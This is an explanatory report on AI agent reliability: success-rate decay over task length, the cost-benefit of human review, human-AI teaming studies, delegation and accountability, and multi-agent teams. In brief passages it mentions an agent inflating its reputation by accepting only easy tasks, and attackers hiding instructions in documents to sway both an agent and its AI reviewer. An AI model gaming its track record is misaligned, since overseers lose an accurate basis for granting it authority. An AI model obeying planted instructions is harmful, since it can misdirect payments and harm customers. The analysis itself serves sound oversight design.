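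The order of the work can matter as well as its division. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a workflow has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, doing everything by hand takes the least human time, because checking each easy step separately takes longer than doing it. If the two easy steps are consecutive, the AI does both and a person checks once. Total human time falls from 28 to about 24 with the same AI and the same steps.

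An insurer could keep people in the work by sending every photograph to a specialist. It could instead ask the plumber for a moisture reading, or pay a fixed sum for every small ceiling repair, so that nobody has to judge a photograph. The handler's role would then end before any AI system could do her job. Forecasts based on when AI will match people at every existing step may therefore put the end of some human roles too late. Such redesigns have drawbacks, though. Fixed payments overcompensate some customers, and dishonest customers will learn what qualifies.

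### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

Few real tasks come with a list of steps and a success rate for each. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model that needs only the time a skilled person would take. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then decays exponentially, like a radioactive substance, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. If T₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

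S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Setting S equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

T_q = T₅₀ × log₂(1/q)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 3.9 hours at 80%, 1.8 hours at 90% and about 10 minutes at 99%. Each further tenfold cut in the allowed failure rate divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it would be one minute.

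The product rule might explain such a curve. If a task consists of many small subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole, doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot necessarily do two. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The subtasks need not be equally long, because under this model the chance of success is the same for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute ones.

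Ord fitted his curve to METR's results for six agents. METR's own curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent and Ord's has one, yet his fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two approaches on a collection of mathematical programming problems, where they also ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Ord called his evidence suggestive and did not claim that the failure rate was exactly constant. He noted that people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicted. People might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the curve might reflect a mixture of more and less able people.

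### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

Ord's formula fits Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. On METR's original set of tasks, the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, from which the formula predicts about 93 minutes at 80%. METR's figure was 27 minutes, less than a third of that.

Other models deviate in the same direction, though usually by less. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies a ratio of about three. The two horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days, so the ratio between them was hardly changing. The data were too limited to measure horizons at success rates such as 95%.

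In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used the Weibull curve, which adds a number k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for a typical AI agent and about 0.37 for people. At the same 50% horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks.

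The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that unsupervised work needs. This calculation applies three curves to an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%:

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes | 31 minutes |
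| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds |

The curves' horizon estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and about 17 at 99%. In the fits to METR's data, the Weibull curve gave 99% horizons a twentieth as long as METR's curve did. Ord concludes that horizons at 99%, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". For Claude Opus 4.5, extending METR's curve through the two published figures gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Ord's original formula gives about four minutes, so an insurer should not rely on either number.

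The failure rate may only appear to fall with task length because the test mixes easier and harder tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easier tasks and one hour on harder ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both. Its 50% horizon on the whole test is three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, whereas a single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. The failure rate appears to fall because the agent rarely completes long tasks of the harder kind, so nearly all of its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

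Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty, typical curves of success against task length are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases, because they show whether the agent keeps failing at the same tasks. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For the five leading models in the original data, the estimates suggested that the rates rise. In METR's newer data, the suggested rise disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The method also relies on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, so the finding of no evidence for a fall is more secure than the suggestion of a rise.

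If mixed difficulty explains the gap between the two horizons, the gap is another effect of uneven capability, which METR's method makes easy to miss. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR assigns each task a single length, an average of the times that several engineers took to complete it successfully. Two half-hour tasks then count as equally long even if one is far harder for AI. Zhao reports that an analysis by Jonas Moss, which allowed for such differences, changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An insurer would do better to find out which kinds of claim its agent gets wrong than to look for a claim length below which the agent is safe.

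### Retries, recovery and consistency

The product rule treats every failed step as final, but agents can often try again. If each attempt at judging a photograph succeeded independently 60% of the time, and a reliable check could identify a correct answer, two attempts would raise the success rate to 84% and five to 99%. The insurer would then no longer need the handler, even if the model had not improved. Software developers can sometimes get close to this by running tests on each attempt. An insurer has no automatic test of whether the damage to a ceiling was judged correctly, and if the handler has to check the attempts, she is still needed.

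The attempts may not be independent either. A photograph that is too dark to judge will be just as dark on the fifth attempt. Zhao cites Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that METR's repeated runs of a model on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If the failure rate were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the four-run horizon would be four times shorter. Failures therefore tend to recur on the same tasks, which makes retries less useful but makes it easier to learn which tasks to send to a person.

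Rabanser and colleagues still found plenty of inconsistency. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Scores were modest for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. However, the consistency score can make progress look worse than it is. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it three times out of five has become more useful, but its score falls from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. It is less likely to explain why many models did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions.

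An agent may also notice and repair a mistake before it finishes. Suppose it gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time. Without repairs, it completes the whole task 8% of the time. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, its success rate rises to 99% per step and 61% for the whole task. Success on long tasks may therefore depend as much on repairing mistakes as on avoiding them.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks whose number of steps could be set exactly, and found that agents rarely recovered from errors. In one task, the agent had to follow a chain in which each link revealed only the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. A constant failure rate that gave 67% at eight links would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen, so the decline was steeper than the product rule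 predicts. On long tasks more generally, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own earlier ones, which may explain the decline.

Those results are a poor guide to the newest agents. Mittal's models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were old by 2026. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were no less prone to build on their own errors, but that models were less prone to do so when they reasoned before answering. Such reasoning has since become common. METR's original paper also found that models were getting much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

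Recovery works only if the agent can still undo the mistake. It can correct a repair estimate while the claim is open, but may not be able to recover money after paying the wrong person. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations. A person is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step, even if the agent is no worse at that step than at the others. Many developers already limit how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. In a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners cited by Ritchie and colleagues, the limit was ten steps or fewer for 68% of agents in production. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would complete ten steps correctly about 60% of the time.

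## When human supervision is worth its cost

A claims handler who checks an agent's work costs the insurer money whether or not she finds a mistake, so her check is worth having only if it prevents larger losses. Let e be the share of claims that the agent gets wrong, c the share of those errors that she catches, L the average loss from an error that gets through, and R the cost of one review. As a simple rule, the insurer should review every claim if:

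e × c × L > R

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer's AI agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a human claims handler catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $20 of her time. Each review then has a 3.5% chance of preventing an error, and it pays for itself if the average error costs more than $20 ÷ 0.035, or about $571. If a better agent gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, the threshold rises to about $5,714. The cost of an error is often much smaller than the claim. For example, an insurer that pays $2,600 for damage worth $2,300 loses $300.

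### Why low-stakes work comes first

With the same catch rate, one review prevents the following expected loss:

| Average loss per error | 5% errors | 0.5% errors | 0.05% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $7 | $0.70 | $0.07 |
| $2,000 | $70 | $7 | $0.70 |
| $20,000 | $700 | $70 | $7 |

When a review costs $20 and the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, the insurer should already leave the claims with the cheapest mistakes unsupervised. It should stop reviewing the middle group once the error rate falls below about 1.4%, and the group with the most expensive mistakes once it falls below about 0.14%. If a mistake costs ten times as much, the error rate must be a tenth as high before the insurer should stop reviewing. A tenfold drop would take a little over three years if the error rate halved every year, so even with steady progress the insurer would have a mixture of supervised and autonomous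 work for a long time.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, includes a real example of this pattern. Narayanan, a computer scientist, found tools that research a question and write a report to be more useful than agents that shop on the web. He attributes much of the difference to the harm errors can do, because a report-writing tool takes no action in the world that could do such harm.

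Better agents shorten the period in which supervision is worth its cost, but cheaper review can prolong it. Suppose that software laid out the photographs, the policy and the repair estimate side by side, cutting the cost of a review from $20 to $5. At 0.5% errors, the threshold would fall from $5,714 to $1,429, and the insurer would have reason to supervise more claims.

### Losses that the average hides

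L should be the loss that remains after the insurer has corrected whatever it can, so irreversible mistakes count for more than reversible ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) applies the same distinction to research, where a laboratory can delegate routine, reversible actions broadly but may need stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. Firms can also make some actions more reversible. For example, an insurer that holds each payment for two days has time to cancel it, although this slows its service.

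The rule also leaves out other people's losses. A customer who is underpaid and never complains costs the insurer nothing, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will review too few low offers.

Rare, very large losses are easy to miss when estimating the average loss from an error. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent sends thousands of customers' records to a stranger. The average loss is then $10,099, which justifies review even if the agent makes errors in only 0.5% of cases. But an insurer that has seen 50 errors has a 61% chance of having seen no $1 million error. In that case, it would estimate the average at $100 and dismiss its handlers. A loss that could bankrupt the firm should count for even more than it does in the average.

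Many copies of one agent can also make the same mistake at once. An insurer that settles 10,000 claims with a 0.5% error rate expects 50 errors. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always fall between 30 and 70. If instead every copy misreads the same clause about storm damage, there may be almost no errors in a calm year and thousands after a hurricane. Both cases could have the same long-run average, but only the second could leave the insurer short of money or facing action from a regulator.

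### Whether a person still improves on the AI

The rule assumes that the handler never turns a correct decision into a wrong one. Let f be the share of correct decisions that she spoils, and suppose that these mistakes cost as much as the agent's. Review is then worthwhile if:

L × [e × c − (1 − e) × f] > R

If the supervisor spoils 1% of correct decisions, the threshold rises only from $571 to $784 when 5% of decisions are wrong. But when only 0.5% are wrong, she causes nearly three mistakes for each one she prevents. No loss is then large enough to justify her review, because higher stakes also make her own mistakes more expensive. High stakes are therefore a reason for supervision only if the supervisor prevents more mistakes than she causes.

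*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether people improve an AI's performance. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone.

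The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team used the same experimental design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

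Over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis had the person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a handler does when she approves a settlement. The losses came from choices between fixed options, where the average effect was −0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, the average effect was +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

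Studies of generative AI show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone, so an employer can't use most of this research to judge whether the person is still worth including. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which supports giving the handler only the steps that the agent does badly. This comparison is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

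Medical trials show how much the design of the collaboration matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone had the highest average (87% in the paper's results, 90% in its abstract), but the difference from the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

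The better design removed most of the loss from including a clinician, but it did not show a gain over the AI alone. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. The AI's second opinion is a weak check on the clinician's answer if that answer influenced it.

People can still improve a capable AI's results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. Some received recommendations from a language model that used a conventional optimisation program. They scored about 10% higher than the model using the program without people, or people using the program without the model, whichever did better.

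*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for these mixed results. In its model, a person working with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone only when the AI's capability is within a certain range. A weak AI may mislead the person more than it helps, and a very strong one does better alone because the person misuses its advice. The range narrows as the person and the AI rely more on the same information. In a study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, so the predictions did not improve average performance. A handler is therefore most likely to help if she knows something the agent does not, such as which local builders inflate their quotes.

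Most of these experiments measured average performance on ordinary cases. A handler whose job is to stop a rare million-dollar mistake might be worth her cost even if her routine corrections did more harm than good. The insurer could then tell her to leave small disagreements alone and step in only when something looks badly wrong.

### Review as a bottleneck

Even a helpful reviewer has limited time. If a review takes fifteen minutes, a handler can complete 32 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing every claim from an agent that settles 1,000 a day would take 32 handlers.

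*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 each active developer was writing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's preferred estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

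The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company mostly closed the gap with automated review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these percentages imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

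He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. The company may have stopped doing reviews that were not worth their cost, or the damage may not have appeared yet, since these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have responded differently.

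Open-source software shows some of the same changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

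Reviewers do not always focus on the riskiest work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### Five ways to use a person's time

The insurer can have a person approve every claim, check a sample, respond to alarms or answer the agent's questions. It can also have another AI system do the reviewing.

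Having a person approve each action catches mistakes before they take effect, but it takes the most time and tires the reviewer, who may start to approve by habit. Zheng and colleagues call an approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. An insurer could test its own handlers by slipping claims with known answers into their queue. It could then measure how many errors the handlers catch and how many correct settlements they wrongly change, the two numbers used in the rule.

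Checking a random sample of claims costs less than checking them all, but the cost per error caught is the same. In the example with 5% errors, checking all 1,000 claims costs $20,000 and catches 35 errors, while checking 100 costs $2,000 and catches three or four. Either way, the insurer pays about $571 per error. A sample is worthwhile because of the information it gives about the other claims. If one fault affects 2% of all claims, a handler who catches 70% of errors has about a 76% chance of finding it in a sample of 100, and the insurer can then correct every copy of the agent. Sampling is much less useful against rare, unrelated mistakes. Even with a perfect reviewer, the insurer would need about 600 correct claims in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.5%.

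With alarms, the agent works until monitoring software detects something suspicious and a person steps in. Suppose that the alarm detects 90% of wrong settlements and also goes off for 2% of correct ones. If the agent gets 5% of settlements wrong, 70% of the alarms are real, but if it gets 0.5% wrong, only 18% are. A larger share of alarms are therefore false as the agent improves, and a handler who has dismissed a run of false alarms may well dismiss the real one. Alarms also fail when an action, such as an instant payment, finishes before anyone can respond.

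An agent that refers only the claims it is unsure about can save far more time, provided that its uncertainty predicts its errors. Suppose it refers 100 of the 1,000 claims to the handler, including 30 of the 50 with errors. She catches 21 of those errors for $2,000, or about $95 each. If the agent's uncertainty predicts errors no better than chance, she catches only three or four. Agents have become better at telling their successes from their failures in some kinds of work but not in others, so the insurer would have to test this on its own claims. Referral can also miss fraud, because an agent deceived by a forged invoice may still be confident.

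AI reviewers can read everything quickly, but they may miss the same errors the agent does. If an agent gets 5% of claims wrong and an AI reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors, 1% of claims remain wrong. If half of the errors come from photographs that mislead both systems, and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest, 3% remain wrong. Using a reviewer model from another company may help. Vaccaro and colleagues did this to audit the agents behind their 2026 analysis, but they caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document to influence both the agent and the reviewer. If only AI reviewers approve the agent's work, the deployment is still autonomous.

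The insurer can combine these methods. It could use an AI reviewer for every claim, have a handler approve unusual or irreversible payments, and sample the rest for faults that both systems missed.

### Authority, accountability and verification

Assigning checks does not settle who may act on a result or who answers for it if it is wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. An insurer that lets an agent pay claims has given it authority, but the insurer also needs to establish who will bear the loss from a wrong payment and how anyone will discover the error.

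One proposal, "contract-first decomposition", treats a task as ready to delegate only when someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator divides the task further until each part can be verified with an available check. In a water-damage claim, software can check the sums, and another agent can compare the cited clause with the policy. This makes supervision cheaper, but it can't make everything verifiable. Each part of a settlement can pass its check while the final offer is unfair to the customer. The insurer must then keep a person to judge whether the offer is fair or accept that nobody is checking.

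Under what the paper calls graduated authority, an agent gains authority as its record grows. An agent that has not yet earned trust works with mandatory oversight and a limit on each transaction, while a trusted one works with little intervention. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Uneven capabilities create the same problem even when the agent doesn't choose its tasks, because a good record on burst pipes is weak evidence that it can handle subsidence. The insurer should therefore grant authority separately for each kind of claim. But an insurer that handles 40 subsidence claims a year would need 15 years to collect the 600 correct settlements mentioned above. For rare kinds of work, people may have to stay involved because the evidence for removing them accumulates too slowly.

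Accountability becomes harder to trace when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the insurer's agent asks a second agent to price a repair, and the second agent gets quotes from a third. The insurer may have no contract with the third agent and no way to inspect its work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the work it commissions and pass signed evidence of the check up the chain. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Today's agents have no legal liability or assets of their own, so the company that supplies or operates the agent would have to accept the liability. If no company is willing to, the agent has good reason to stop and ask a person.

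Requiring a human to sign off does not by itself solve the accountability problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control are placed in the process to absorb the blame. A claims handler who must approve 1,000 settlements a day is in that position. Her approval may protect the insurer's reputation but does little for the customers.

Supervision can also become less effective over time. If agents settle all the routine claims, handlers lose the practice they need to judge the difficult ones, and they catch a smaller share of errors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could have done, to maintain their skills. Some claims would then cost more to settle, in order to keep human review useful.

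The paper proposes the framework but reports no experiment showing that it works. The safeguards also cost money, and according to the paper, competition will probably push agents to skip expensive checks. The paper therefore calls for mandatory verification of some kinds of work, such as financial transactions. This would address a weakness in the supervision rule, which can lead an insurer to stop reviewing even when its customers would bear most of the losses.

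## When many agents do better than one

If an insurer's AI agent misjudges photographs, the insurer could give that step to another agent that is better at photographs, instead of to a person. The idea of patchwork AGI is that a group with enough agents, and a good way of matching each step to the right one, might do work that demands broad ability even though every agent in it has serious gaps.

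### The argument for patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues think that today's agents already have the complementary skills that such a network needs. Agents differ in their tools and in their scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it instructions and organises its steps. Developers usually build scaffolding for one kind of work, which often makes an agent worse at other kinds, so agents can specialise even when they run on the same model. An orchestrator can send each step to the most skilled agent or one with the right tools, and divide any step that no agent can do.

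Cost also favours specialists. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. An insurer, for example, has little reason to pay for a frontier model to add up a builder's invoice. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper even if the best general models become much cheaper.

Agents can combine their skills only if they can find and understand one another. Two shared standards help them do this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange tasks and messages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. The network will stay sparse if connecting a new agent remains difficult, but it could grow very quickly if connecting one becomes almost effortless.

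A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, because tests of individual agents would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues would instead look for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone. A network that used people to fill some gaps, such as by hiring a surveyor to inspect a ceiling, would still count in a weaker sense if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

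### What specialists add and what handovers cost

Suppose that settling a claim takes four steps, and that the best single agent succeeds 95% of the time at reading the policy, 95% at pricing the repair, 40% at judging the photographs and 50% at checking for fraud. All four steps must succeed, and errors are independent. These invented figures give the following results:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Claims settled correctly |
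|---|---|---|
| The best single agent does everything | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.50 | 18% |
| Each step goes to a specialist that succeeds 95% of the time | 0.95⁴ | 81% |
| The same specialists, with three handovers that each succeed 95% of the time | 0.95⁴ × 0.95³ | 70% |
| Specialists without handover losses, but no agent exceeds 40% at photographs | 0.95³ × 0.40 | 34% |

Using specialists raises the success rate from 18% to 81% without any agent becoming general. Handovers lower that rate by 11 points, because an agent may leave out something that the next one needs. A weakness that all the agents share lowers it far more. The group is only as good at each step as its best member, so routing helps only where the agents' weaknesses differ.

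Copies of one model may well share the same weaknesses. Telling one copy that it is an expert in water damage does not give it knowledge that the others lack, although giving it a database of past repairs might. Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage because copies are less likely to be misaligned with one another, but copying also makes a shared blind spot more likely. Using models from several companies should help, but Epoch AI found that scores on different tests are correlated, which suggests that the best model for one step will often be the best for the next.

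Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show how shared failures limit the value of extra copies. Let ε be the chance that one copy fails and ρ the correlation between the copies' failures. In their simplest example, all the copies fail together at least this often, however many there are:

ρ × ε

If one copy misjudges 60% of photographs and the correlation between copies' errors is 0.5, all copies will fail together on at least 30% of photographs. With no correlation, ten copies would all fail together on only 0.6%, though the insurer would still need a way to recognise the right answer.

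### Sudden gains from a better orchestrator

The four-step example assumes that the orchestrator always picks the right agent. Suppose instead that each step has one specialist with a 95% success rate, that every other agent succeeds 40% of the time, and that the orchestrator picks the specialist half the time. The group settles 21% of claims correctly. A new orchestrator that picks the specialist 95% of the time raises this to 72% with the same specialists.

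Collective ability could therefore rise abruptly while individual agents improve slowly or not at all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that skills might accumulate gradually across the network, or that a better orchestration framework might suddenly combine existing skills. Regulators and the insurer would have little warning of a sudden rise if they tested agents only one at a time.

Anchan and Sen cite work by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 by designing a way to divide a task that involved a lot of context. Automated frameworks for organising agents failed on the same task, and elsewhere they nearly always did worse than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. The model was evidently capable of much more than its first score suggested, but people had to find the right way to divide the work. A sudden rise in *general*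 ability would require an orchestrator that could find such divisions for many kinds of task.

### How teams compare with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets its agents exchange messages directly. The study tested these five architectures on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 configurations, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same.

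| Work | One agent's average success rate | Best team's relative change | Worst team's relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
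| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

These are relative changes. For example, the best team at financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all the benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, because large gains and large losses nearly cancelled out. The results for software and command-line work are the least certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

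The transcripts help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent searched one source after another and covered fewer of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

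Communication also left fewer tokens for the task itself. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The budget averaged only 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, or several pages of text, so messages may have taken more tokens away from reasoning than they would with a larger budget.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model of how performance varies with the models, tasks and teams. If P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is roughly:

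0.040 − 0.236 × P

The effect reaches zero when P is 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Their rule matched the results for 94% of the model-benchmark combinations in software and command-line work. The rule also makes intuitive sense because a strong single agent leaves a team less to improve on, while the team still has the overhead of coordination.

The exact threshold is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect of adding agents could reach zero well above or below 45%. The second number, which represents the ceiling itself, lost statistical significance both when the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses and when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. They call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes both checks shows only that systems do better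 on tasks where a single agent also does better. The office tasks are also an exception to the rule, because one kind of team outperformed a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out results (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's intelligence score, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data, and its predictions of success rates were poor on a benchmark left out of the fitting. An insurer should therefore test a team on its own claims before relying on the 45% rule.

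### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, which had no central check, and 4.4-fold in centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't mean that an insurer's unchecked team would make 17 times as many wrong payments.

Task failure rates show a very different pattern. Averaged over all six benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate. The regression also found no clear separate effect of error amplification on performance.

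Central checking still seems useful. Agents in centralised teams omitted a necessary fact in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8–25.2% for single agents. But the independent teams were an especially weak form of unchecked teamwork, because they didn't even take a majority vote. Their results show the danger of combining unverified answers, and are weaker evidence about teams that have a simple way to choose between answers.

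### Comparisons at equal cost

A team often makes many more model calls than a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use that computation. A developer can ask a model the same question several times and take a vote, let one agent think for longer, or have agents read and respond to one another's work.

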